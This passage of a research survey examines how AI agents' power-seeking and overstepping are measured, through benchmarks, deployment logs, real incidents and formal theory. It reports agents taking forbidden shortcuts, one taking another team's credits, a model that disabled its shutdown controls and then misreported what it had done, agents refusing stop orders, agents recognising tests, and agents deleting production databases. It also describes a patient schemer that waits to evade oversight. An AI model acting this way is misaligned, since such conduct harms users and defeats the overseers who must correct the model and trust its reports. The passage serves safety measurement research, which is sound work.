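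Ten models attempted eight variants of each of seven tasks three times, for 1,680 runs in total. They took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of these (66.3%), while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Three of the tasks accounted for 73 of the 86.

The table shows how the 86 cases divide among the variants. The counts are calculated from the totals and differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report.

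| Variant | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Baseline, with monitoring | 6 |
| Baseline, with vague rules | 14 |
| Baseline, with critical stakes | 4 |
| Baseline, with critical stakes in existential terms | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

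The total includes 18 cases in which the shortcut was permitted and so wasn't a violation. Excluding both permitted variants leaves 68 cases in 1,260 runs, or 5.4%, which is close to the overall rate.

The two permitted variants come close to Kenton and colleagues' test of cutting the link between an act and its result. Both allowed the agent to take the shortcut, but in one the shortcut did not help with the task. The agent took the shortcut in 17 cases when it helped and in 1 when it did not, a fall of 7.6 percentage points. An agent that took the shortcut out of habit, like the invoice-matching agent that always requests administrator rights, would have kept taking it when it did not help.

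If every run were independent, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 17 to 1 only about once in 7,000 times. But the runs are not independent, because each model repeated each task three times and a few models and tasks supplied most of the cases. The result is still good evidence that these agents, as a group, took shortcuts because of what the shortcuts achieved, but it doesn't show this for any single model.

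The contrast shows that the agent's goal was the assigned task. An agent that wanted credits or a longer-lived machine for its own purposes would have had a reason to take the shortcut even when it didn't help with the task. This happened in only one of 210 runs, so the experiment provides almost no sign of such a hidden goal.

Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the number of cases from 4 to 37, an increase of 15.7 percentage points. Even then, agents refrained in most runs. In the cloud-credit task, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 both followed the official steps and ended up 500 credits short. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later.

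Most agents that took a shortcut had some awareness of the proper procedure. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had language models review the records of all 86 cases, and the review confirmed a deliberate-looking shortcut in 83. In two of the other three, the scoring program had apparently mistaken reading a file for writing to it. In 74 of the 83 confirmed cases, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy before acting. People haven't validated these classifications, and opening a policy doesn't prove that a model understood it. But we would expect an agent aiming at the task to try the official route, run into an obstacle and then turn to something that works, and carelessness doesn't easily explain that sequence.

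### Access beyond what the task needs

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) puts models in charge of a simulated Linux server and tests for power-seeking by checking whether the agent takes more access than each task needs. For example, an agent asked to create an account with read-only access has taken too much if it also gives itself unrestricted control of the server. Using extra privileges doesn't count as power-seeking if the task requires them.

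Seven models each ran ten long sessions under each of four conditions, working through the same ten tasks in every session, for a total of 2,800 tasks. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also one of the models tested. It read each agent's commands and stated reasoning and flagged 51 tasks for power-seeking, of which human annotators confirmed 40. The researchers had already revised the judge's instructions several times because earlier versions flagged even more harmless behaviour. After correction for the remaining errors, the rates for individual models ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

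In a positive control, a test in which the behaviour should certainly appear, Gemini 2.5 Pro received instructions to acquire extra privileges, expand its role and ignore signals to stop. The judge flagged all 40 runs. This shows that the judge can detect blatant power-seeking, but uninstructed power-seeking might be subtler.

The correction assumes that the judge missed no cases. The annotators reviewed 51 randomly chosen tasks that the judge had not flagged, and then others, though Azarm and colleagues don't say how many. They found no power-seeking in any of them and extended this result to all 2,749 unflagged tasks. But a clean sample of 51 can't rule out a miss rate of 5%, which would mean about 137 missed cases, compared with the 40 they found. The further checks make that rate less likely.

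Some of the confirmed cases are doubtful examples of power-seeking. Gemini 2.5 Pro accounts for more than half of the corrected total. After finishing a task, it often started the next one in the queue without waiting for instructions, guessing what to do from the task's name. Azarm and colleagues attribute some of this to hallucination. The agent was going beyond its assignment, but it may have taken the visible queue as permission to continue.

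The score leaves out the most common form of resistance, which is refusing an order to stop. In some runs, the researchers sent the agent a security alert telling it to abandon its task, with a verification code that had appeared in its original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60–70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused to comply in about 40% of runs. Azarm and colleagues put this in a separate category, "resistance to goal modification", although their definition of power-seeking includes evading oversight. Opus's stated reason was that the alert came through the user's channel, so an attacker might have stolen the code. This suspicion was wrong, but a careful administrator might have shared it. An overseer would still want to know when an agent refuses to stop, whatever its reason.

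In two of the four conditions, the instructions threatened the agent with termination if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. The threat didn't increase power-seeking overall. The judge flagged 2% of tasks in the baseline and 1% with the threat alone, a difference of only seven cases. But Opus went back to repair earlier failures much more often under threat, and wrote that it was trying to get above 70%. Azarm and colleagues interpret this as self-preservation, but it could equally be an attempt to meet the target in its instructions. A follow-up experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the target but replacing termination with a milder penalty, such as having to write a report.

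### The effect of pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) puts agents under much heavier pressure. Its 979 scenarios cover high-risk fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, with simulated tools that can't cause real harm. In each scenario, an agent can use a safe tool or a forbidden one, and its instructions explain the harm the forbidden tool would do. The safe tool always returns an error, so the agent can finish the task only by using the forbidden one. It then receives up to 12 increasingly urgent messages about, for example, a deadline, the company's finances or the agent's own replacement.

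The 12 models, from 2024 and 2025, used the forbidden tool in an average of 18.6% of scenarios before any pressure, and in 46.9% by the end. The final figure rose to 64.2% when the tool had a harmless-sounding name, though its function and the warnings were unchanged. When the researchers asked the models whether they were allowed to use the tool, they answered "no" over 99% of the time. This supports Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's argument that a model's answers are a poor guide to how it acts.

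Pressure may not explain the entire increase. The score records whether an agent *ever* used the forbidden tool, and each new message gave it up to 12 more turns. An agent with a small, constant chance of using the tool on each turn would also score higher by the end. Some models nearly always used the tool immediately after a message, which suggests that the messages mattered. Measuring how much of the effect came from pressure would require a comparison with neutral messages.

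In *Instrumental Choices*, raising the stakes made no difference. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the PropensityBench result, because the official route was open in the high-stakes variants, so the agents had little reason to break the rules. Pressure may matter mainly when an agent has no permitted way to succeed. *Instrumental Choices* didn't test this, because it didn't combine critical stakes with a blocked route.

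Violation rates from tests that leave no honest way to succeed are weak evidence of how often an agent would misbehave in ordinary work. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests agents that look for security weaknesses under contract, acknowledges this limit in its own results. Every task forces the agent to choose between reaching its goal and staying within the permitted scope, so the violation rates are an upper bound for jobs where a permitted route exists. An overseer applying such a rate to a real workplace would also need to know how often the permitted routes there fail.

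### Who decides what was necessary

SABench, Instrumental Choices and SysAdmin count different things, so their rates aren't comparable.

| | SABench | Instrumental Choices | SysAdmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Any change not on a list | A particular shortcut in each task | Any action in five categories that goes beyond the task |
| Who decides | The designers, in advance | The designers, in advance | A judge model, afterwards, with human checks |
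| Rate | 15.2% of runs | 5.1% of runs | 1.4% of tasks |

Classifying changes in advance makes the scoring repeatable, but the classifications can still be wrong. Three outside annotators judged 106 changes from SABench without knowing how the benchmark had classified them. They reached a clear majority on 78, and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those. In a separate exercise, annotators agreed that the agent should ask for clarification in only 10 of 13 supposedly ambiguous tasks.

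The choice of rule also strongly affects the total. If SABench counted only the changes that someone outside the office could see, its overall rate would fall from 15.2% to 7.6%. The ranking of the models would stay much the same, so the benchmark is more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often any of them oversteps.

A judge that reads the whole record can detect misbehaviour that the designers didn't anticipate, but it also has to determine what each task required. Azarm and colleagues told their judge to ignore unnecessary use of administrator privileges where this was standard practice. That makes sense as a way to avoid false alarms, but the benchmark then leaves out some of the unnecessary access it is supposed to measure.

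The scoring method also affects which acts are detected. Li and colleagues compare the simulated services before and after each run, which would miss any change that the agent reversed before the run ended. In one run of Instrumental Choices, Gemini 3.1 Pro disabled the controls that were about to shut down its training run, restored them, and reported that it had avoided bypassing them. The scoring program detected this because it also checked for signs of interference during the run.

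### Sensitivity to wording and to being tested

Small changes in the instructions can have a larger effect than the differences between models. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of each coding task, identical except that one included a paragraph stating what the user had authorised. When they removed the paragraph, the share of runs in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did something out of scope rose from 0% to 17.1%. The version with the paragraph tests whether an agent obeys a written limit, while the other requires the agent to work out the limit for itself, as it often would in practice.

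The software around the model also affects how often it acts out of scope. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on which coding product it ran in. The lowest rates came from a product that asks the user before continuing. A benchmark score therefore applies to a particular combination of model, instructions and software, and an overseer who changes any of these can't rely on the old score.

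SABench and Instrumental Choices show the same sensitivity. In SABench, three models caused 52–71% less collateral damage when instructed to stop and ask before sending anything outside the office or changing anything the user hadn't named, but their success rates fell by 13–17 percentage points. In a follow-up to Instrumental Choices, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. A reminder to report obstacles instead of breaking the rules cut this to 4 of 18, as did an official way to report being stuck. In SysAdmin, by contrast, warning the agent that someone would review its work for shortcuts made almost no difference to power-seeking, which was already rare.

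A reminder might work because the agent had given the rule too little weight, or because it leads the agent to think that someone is checking. The second possibility is a problem for all of these benchmarks, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched their transcripts for signs that the model had recognised a test and found 11 clear cases in 1,680 runs. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it would "fail an alignment test" if it broke the policy, and it kept to the rules. In another, it suspected that it was in a security exercise but still took the shortcut.

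The search could find only suspicions that the models had written out, so the true number may be much higher. Some of the other benchmarks also look more like tests. SysAdmin shows agents their test results as they work, and SABench supplies the entire office's contents as text in the prompt. When models can recognise a test, low scores are harder to interpret than high ones. A model that took no shortcuts may have been well behaved or may have spotted the test. A model that took many probably wasn't trying to impress an examiner, though it could have treated the scenario as a game in which breaking the rules did no harm.

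## What records of deployed agents can and cannot show

Records of agents doing real work are less artificial than benchmarks, since nobody designed the tasks around a trap. They also show how much freedom people give their agents, which a benchmark can't. Lassiter and Bent note that most evaluations of an agent's autonomy (how much it acts without its user's involvement) rely on capability benchmarks instead.

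### Length of work, approvals and irreversible actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some of the most detailed field data, covering late 2025 and early 2026. It uses data from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions, and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, which lets other companies' software use Claude. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message.

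The researchers timed each Claude Code turn from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The growth was smooth across model releases, so better models probably don't explain all of it. The researchers call turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy, partly because a more capable model can do the same work in less time.

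New users let Claude Code run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people stop checking every step and instead watch for trouble. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction.

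The agent also stopped on its own. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 12% of its stops were to request missing credentials or access.

Claude itself classified the calls in the API sample. It judged that 73% had some human involvement and that only 0.8% took irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%). When the researchers checked by hand, they found that Claude sometimes classified calls as having human involvement when they had none, so they treat the human-involvement figures as upper bounds. But people may review an agent's work later in ways the API doesn't record.

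The 0.8% figure is the share of calls that were irreversible, and the share of jobs that included an irreversible call could be much higher. If a typical job took 125 calls and ended with one email to a customer, 0.8% of calls would be irreversible, but every job would include one. Anthropic can't rule this out, because it has no reliable way to link separate API calls into sessions. It also can't tell whether an action was real or part of a test. One of the riskiest groups of calls involved hiding code that steals access keys inside ordinary software features, and the researchers believe many such calls were security tests. They also left out any group of calls that came from too few customers, so the results wouldn't include one company's strangely behaving agent.

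A person's approval may also be weak evidence of oversight. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that if people approve everything as a formality, the agent is more autonomous than its settings suggest. It recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals. It also suggests inserting harmless but wrong proposals to see whether reviewers notice, and having software block those actions before they take effect.

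No other laboratory appears to have published comparable figures on approvals and irreversible actions. Studies of other companies' data mostly describe what people use agents for, which is mainly programming. Anthropic has since analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026, to see whether people without coding experience can direct an agent through technical work.

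### Access

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute measured what agents could do rather than what they did. Stein collected 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Some tools only read or analyse data, while "action" tools change something, for example by editing a file or sending money. Action tools' share of total use rose from 27% to 65% over the period, driven by general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Most action tools were for medium-stakes work such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions were growing fast.

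Stein measured use by counting downloads, which was possible for 42,498 of the tools. A download doesn't show that an agent ever called the tool. Stein also cites a survey of 306 people who had deployed agents, which found that most of those agents did tasks with only a few steps.

A count of tools, like the original definition of empowerment, concerns what an agent could do. But a single tool that controls a browser may add far more to what an agent can bring about than ten tools for editing the same file.

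### Outside reviews

Outsiders seldom see a developer's logs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, had unusual access in a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusion that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. This judgement concerns what could happen and doesn't measure how often agents overstep.

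METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), drew on less evidence, because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report on its models. Anthropic could veto publication but removed nothing. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

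Even a developer with full access can miss things in its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases where Claude broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts it had overlooked. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, but found no other cases as serious. These incidents happened in tests, not in customers' use, but anyone searching deployment logs has the same difficulty knowing which records to search and what to look for. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment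 and security efforts* reports that the company has since extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

### Two deleted databases

In late April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026), the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a practice copy of the system, when a credential didn't match. It searched for a fix without asking for help and found an access token in an unrelated file. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a single call to the cloud provider, Railway, then deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes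 company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

Anthropic's figures would barely have reflected this deletion. Nine seconds is a fifth of the median turn in Claude Code, and the deletion was one call among what may have been hundreds. A list of the access that PocketOS had deliberately granted might well have omitted the token. It is also unclear whether the deletion counts as irreversible, since ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) says that Railway's chief executive later helped to restore data. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* describes another case, in which a Claude Code agent deleted the live database of DataTalks.Club and Amazon's cloud service recovered it within 24 hours. The command in the log can look the same whether or not the provider can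 recover the data.

Empowerment would have been high before anything went wrong, because the agent could reach the token and use it to delete the database. But the overseer would have had to know about the token to measure this.

Effective empowerment averages over many runs, so it would barely have changed. Suppose an agent in a certain state deletes the database once in 10,000 visits. The choice between deleting and not deleting then has an entropy of about 0.0015 bits, so it can add no more than that to the average. The score for the deletion alone could be as high as 13.3 bits, because the action makes a 1-in-10,000 outcome certain. An alarm based on single actions might therefore work, but only if the estimator had already learned from earlier deletions what a deletion call does.

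MEG can show little from a single run. The agent's actions fit both the goal of fixing the credential problem and the goal of deleting the database, though only the first explains why it was looking for credentials. According to the summary in TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, when Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it told him it had guessed and skipped basic checks. That fits carelessness, but a model's later account of its own conduct is weak evidence of what caused it. A better test would be to rerun the task on a copy of the system with a matching credential and see whether the agent still deletes anything.

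Side-effect measures would have shown the loss most clearly. Relative reachability would have been high if the data could not be recovered. SABench's count of collateral damage would also have included the deletion, but with the same weight as any other unauthorised change, such as an unwanted comment on a ticket.

An earlier incident leaves less doubt about what the user had authorised. Fortune (2025) reports that a coding agent from Replit wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives during a "code and action freeze" declared by its user, Jason Lemkin. The freeze permitted no changes to the live system, so every change the agent made there was collateral damage.

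### Why logs do not show causal influence

An office agent posts a closing notice on every ticket that the user has already set to close, and on no others. Half of all tickets are set to close. All of these close, and none of the others do. The agent's action and the outcome therefore share 1 bit of information, even though the agent has no effect on whether a ticket closes.

A second agent works in an office where the user's setting is only a request, and the ticket system closes a ticket when the agent's message appears. This agent causes every closure, but it also posts only when the user has asked. The two offices produce identical logs:

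P(closed | message) = 1 and P(closed | no message) = 0

To tell them apart, an engineer has to set the messages from outside, for instance by posting them on tickets chosen at random. In the first office, half the tickets will close with or without a message:

P(closed | do(message)) = P(closed | do(no message)) = 0.5

In the second office, these two probabilities are 1 and 0. The agent's empowerment over whether the ticket closes is therefore zero in the first office and 1 bit in the second.

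Recording the user's setting does not distinguish the two agents. Both have an effective empowerment of 1 bit if the log omits the setting and zero if the log includes it, because each agent's action is completely predictable from the setting. Zero is correct for the first agent but wrong for the second. The log can't show which agent is which because it never contains a ticket that the user set to close but on which the agent stayed silent.

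An unreliable record of the setting gives a score in between. If the log records the wrong setting in one case in ten, both agents score 0.47 bits, and the first agent's entire score is spurious.

MEG handles the example correctly if the overseer knows how the ticket system works. The first agent can't affect whether tickets close, so its MEG towards closing them is zero, and its MEG towards keeping people correctly informed is 1 bit. But the overseer would have to learn how the system works from something other than the log.

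Comparing approved actions with rejected ones doesn't reliably show what the actions caused, because reviewers reject the actions they expect to go badly. If tickets turn out better after approved actions, the reviewers may have been good at spotting the difficult tickets. A company could avoid this problem by blocking a small random share of harmless actions, such as routine announcements, and comparing the results with those of the actions that went ahead. Randomly approving risky actions, such as database deletions, would be unwise.

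### What each measure needs

The table lists what an overseer would need to compute each measure for a deployed agent, and what is most likely to be missing.

| Measure | What it needs | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | The result of every available action in each state | Results of actions the agent never takes |
| Effective empowerment | Linked records of states, actions and later states, over many runs with varied goals | Facts about the state that the agent never read, and sometimes the links |
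| MEG | Candidate goals, the options at each decision, and where other choices would have led | The options not taken and their results |
| Adaptation test | Behaviour before and after a change in what actions do | The deliberate change |
| Side effects | The state afterwards and a baseline | The baseline |
| Collateral damage | Every change made and a statement of what the user authorised | The statement |

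Deployed agents are given varied goals because thousands of users ask for different things. But nobody controls the mix of goals, so an agent's effective empowerment may change even when the agent stays the same, as it did for the cheese-seeker.

No published study appears to have computed empowerment or MEG on deployment data. Song and colleagues suggest using EELMA for monitoring, but they ran it on games and on simulated websites and customer-service tasks. EELMA needs observations and actions in order, which complete coding sessions would roughly provide but isolated API calls would not.

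The missing statement of authorisation is probably the easiest gap to fill, because an employer can write one before the agent starts. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes several measures that depend on such a statement, including the share of unauthorised actions that an agent carries out without referring them to a person. It also proposes measuring the share of supposedly reversible actions that people can undo within a stated time. A list of permitted changes, like SABench's, would have ruled out the deletion at PocketOS without anyone having to foresee it, whereas a list of forbidden actions might not have mentioned a token in an unrelated file.

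## Whether the measures track what makes agents dangerous

The usual reason for watching an agent's influence, which Cannell gives, is that more options help with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this idea the instrumental convergence thesis in 2012. If the thesis is right, a capable system whose goals differ from its owner's will tend to gather power, and people may lose theirs.

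Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that three claims are conflated here. "Goal Realization" says that power would help with a wide range of goals. "Goal Pursuit" says that a wide range of agents would probably seek it. "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" adds that they would seek so much power that succeeding would permanently and disastrously disempower humanity. The fear of catastrophe depends on this last claim, which is much harder to establish. Thorstad notes that he has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

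### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The best-known formal support comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. (Alexander Turner also helped to develop AUP, the side-effect penalty.) They define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

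R is a reward function representing one goal, and V*(s) is the total discounted reward the agent would collect by pursuing that goal perfectly. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose a lift passenger stays wherever the lift takes her, and each floor is worth a random amount between 0 and 1 to her. If the lift serves only one floor, she gets 0.5 on average. With two floors she can pick the better one, and her average rises to 0.67. It is 0.985 with 64 floors and 0.999 with 1,024. Her empowerment, which depends on how many floors she can choose between, is 0, 1, 6 and 10 bits in these four cases. POWER measures what the choice is worth to her, so it barely rises beyond 64 floors.

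POWER also depends on which goals go into the average. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal considered is to be shut down, shutdown has the highest POWER. Their theorems therefore compare what happens when the same rewards are shuffled among the states. Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room and stay in whichever of two places it prefers. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to shutdown and the two places in six ways. A far-sighted agent shuts down in the two cases where shutdown gets the 3, and enters the room in the other four.

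Suppose two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and the options in one part include a copy of the options in the other. The general result is that the action leading to more options is optimal under at least as many shuffles as the other action. The researchers call an action power-seeking if it leads to states with more POWER than the alternative does. An agent can take such an action without wanting power or noticing that it has gained any.

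Turner and colleagues' proofs apply to agents that act optimally in an environment with a finite number of states. They leave trained, real-world systems to future work and make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible. They conjecture, but don't prove, that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### Thorstad's objections

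Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that such theorems show that agents tend to keep their options open and avoid shutdown, which is far from showing that they will disempower humanity. An agent that becomes better able to achieve its goals may want to save whales. He also cites an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering people could close off options, since it might leave fewer agents to interact with. This objection seems right, and the conjecture about resources doesn't answer it.

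Thorstad also doubts that we can learn anything about a real agent from shuffled rewards, because a real agent acts on the goals it has. Someone deciding whether to help an old lady across the street could instead rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values of these outcomes would make a crime the best option, but having more crimes to choose from doesn't make a decent person more likely to commit one. The number of shuffles that favour a crime matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with the shuffled values.

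*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how training could favour power-seeking, without counting how many goals favour it. Gaining power often leads to results that people reward. If people penalise power-seeking only when they notice it, they may teach the agent to seek power discreetly, or in places that nobody monitors closely. This is a hypothesis about training, but it is the kind of premise that Thorstad says the power-seeking theorems lack.

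Another of his objections replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most shuffles favour going there. Then either engineers can remove the threat by telling agents about Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent will regard all of Dreamland's states as much the same. But if an agent can do that, counting states was already a poor guide to whether it would avoid shutdown.

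The second answer is more plausible, but it requires someone to decide which differences between states could matter to the agent, a difficulty that also affects MEG. An accounting agent, for example, may care about the difference between two ledgers but not between two sheep. The count is therefore informative only if the overseer already knows something about the agent's goals.

Thorstad adds that misalignment would have to be extreme to cause a catastrophe. A system that values green tea slightly too much is misaligned but hardly a threat. He expects models that understand human morality to avoid the worst mistakes, and reports that GPT-4o refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. The refusal is weak evidence of how a model would act, since models in PropensityBench often used tools that they said were forbidden.

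The occasional shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices* give some support for Goal Pursuit on a small scale, but no test of this kind could establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

### Tarsney's partial defence

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to identify what is true in the idea that they will. He considers an agent that faces a series of choices and chance events and maximises its expected utility. Because its goals are unknown, he treats its utilities as random, with no outcome favoured in advance. At each point, the agent can choose among certain *lotteries*, which assign probabilities to the final outcomes. It has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

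If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, a randomly chosen agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will even accept a small risk to reach it. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because a living agent can usually do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had died.

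But most real choices involve trade-offs. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that likes all the outcomes but one should choose the first position, where it is certain to avoid the bad outcome instead of facing it with probability 1/6. An agent that likes only one outcome should choose the second, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2 instead of 1/3.

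The agent's empowerment is 0.42 bits in the first position and 0.21 in the second, but the agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second. Tarsney proves that no other score would solve the problem, because any complete ranking of positions will sometimes fail to predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

His result is more worrying for agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most goals would favour taking that chance, unless the agent could already do very well without it or would lose a lot by trying. The argument gives much less reason to expect power-seeking in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and nobody can get close to controlling everything.

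Tarsney also notes that one agent can gain power without another losing it. If friends ordering a pizza would each accept any topping another suggested, every one of them has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when people want different things and won't give way. An overseer therefore can't use how much control an AI has gained to work out how much people have lost.

### Having power, seeking it and misusing it

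Empowerment and POWER measure how much power an agent has. To check whether it is seeking more, an overseer can look for actions that increase these scores, as AUP does, or for access that the task didn't require, as SysAdmin does. Neither method shows the agent's motive. Finding that requires a further test, such as making the access useless. Misuse depends on what people permitted, so a count of unauthorised changes comes closest to measuring it.

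A powerful but obedient agent shows why empowerment, side effects and goal-directedness need separate scores. Suppose an agent runs a company's payroll and does exactly what each request says. It has high empowerment and causes no collateral damage. It also has a high MEG for carrying out requests, provided the overseer's description of its goal includes them. The high empowerment is still a valid warning, because it shows what would be at stake if a thief gave the instructions or an updated model stopped following them.

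Suppose an agent with read-only access tries every day to delete the audit log. Several measures do not detect these attempts. The agent's empowerment over the log is zero, and so is its MEG for deleting the log, because nothing it does can affect the outcome. Everitt and colleagues' score is undefined, because the best the agent could do is no better than chance and the formula would divide by zero. SABench does not count attempted changes that fail. To detect these attempts, the overseer could count them alongside actual changes, or leave a harmless decoy log that the agent can delete.

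The hardest agent to detect is one that waits to misbehave until it is likely to succeed. Such an agent might value taking over the payroll at 1, being caught at 0, and carrying on obediently at 0.6. It will then wait as long as its chance of success is below 60%. While it waits, it behaves just like an obedient agent, so any score calculated from their behaviour will be the same for both. If an upgrade raises its chance of success from 50% to 70%, it will act, although its goal hasn't changed. A staged opportunity might expose it sooner, but only if it didn't recognise the test.

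### Measuring what people lose

Some researchers propose measuring people's power instead of the AI's. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count the goals that a person could attain:

W = log₂ Σ V(g)²

The sum is over all the goals the person might have, and V(g) is the probability that they would attain goal g if they had it. This probability depends on their knowledge and habits, and on what other people and the AI do. Calculating the sum doesn't require knowing which goal the person actually has.

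A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. If they instead choose between two coin tosses, with a different outcome for each side of each coin, they can attain any of four outcomes with probability 1/2. Their power W is then log₂(4 × 1/4), or zero, because W squares the probabilities, which gives more weight to outcomes a person can rely on. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, because one can always tell from the outcome which option the person chose.

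This measure, W, also detects a loss that effective empowerment does not. The resident who always goes home to the twelfth floor has an effective empowerment of zero. If someone rewires the lift so that all 64 buttons lead to the ground floor, she can no longer get home. Her effective empowerment is still zero, but W falls from 6 bits to zero.

A total could hide a loss of power by the weakest people, so *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* combines individual scores with a formula that favours equality. In its simplest form, this is

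P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−W)

where the sum is over people. Two people with 3 bits each give a P of 2. If one has 5 bits and the other has 1, P drops to 0.91, even though the total is the same. Heitzig and Potham want AI systems to pursue an objective of this kind. From simplified examples, they argue that such systems would follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes, but they leave large-scale tests to later work. As a warning signal, W has the weakness that V(g) depends on what the AI is going to do. If an overseer wrongly assumes that a patient schemer will remain obedient, people will appear to have plenty of power.

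Yang and colleagues tested whether helping one person could reduce another's control. In their simulated grids, a user and a bystander walked to a series of randomly placed goals while an assistant moved boxes. The researchers trained the assistant to increase the user's effective empowerment, and nothing in its training referred to the bystander. They then compared the bystander's effective empowerment with what it would have been under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random:

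disempowerment = bystander's empowerment with the reference assistant − with the trained assistant

The assistant disempowered the bystander in 27–96% of the generated environments, depending on the conditions. On the same layouts, the rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, and more capable assistants didn't always disempower the bystander more often.

These percentages show how often bystanders lost influence, not how much they lost. The simulated people also followed fixed strategies, whereas a colleague who could never get a meeting room because of someone else's scheduling assistant would soon start booking earlier or complain. But the experiment shows that people can lose influence to an assistant that isn't trying to take it, so a test for harmful goals could miss the problem.

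Yang and colleagues argue that relative reachability and AUP can also miss a bystander's loss of influence. A bystander may still be able to end up in all the same places, but only because others take them there. Their own actions would then make less difference, and a measure of where they can end up wouldn't detect that.

### Influence through advice

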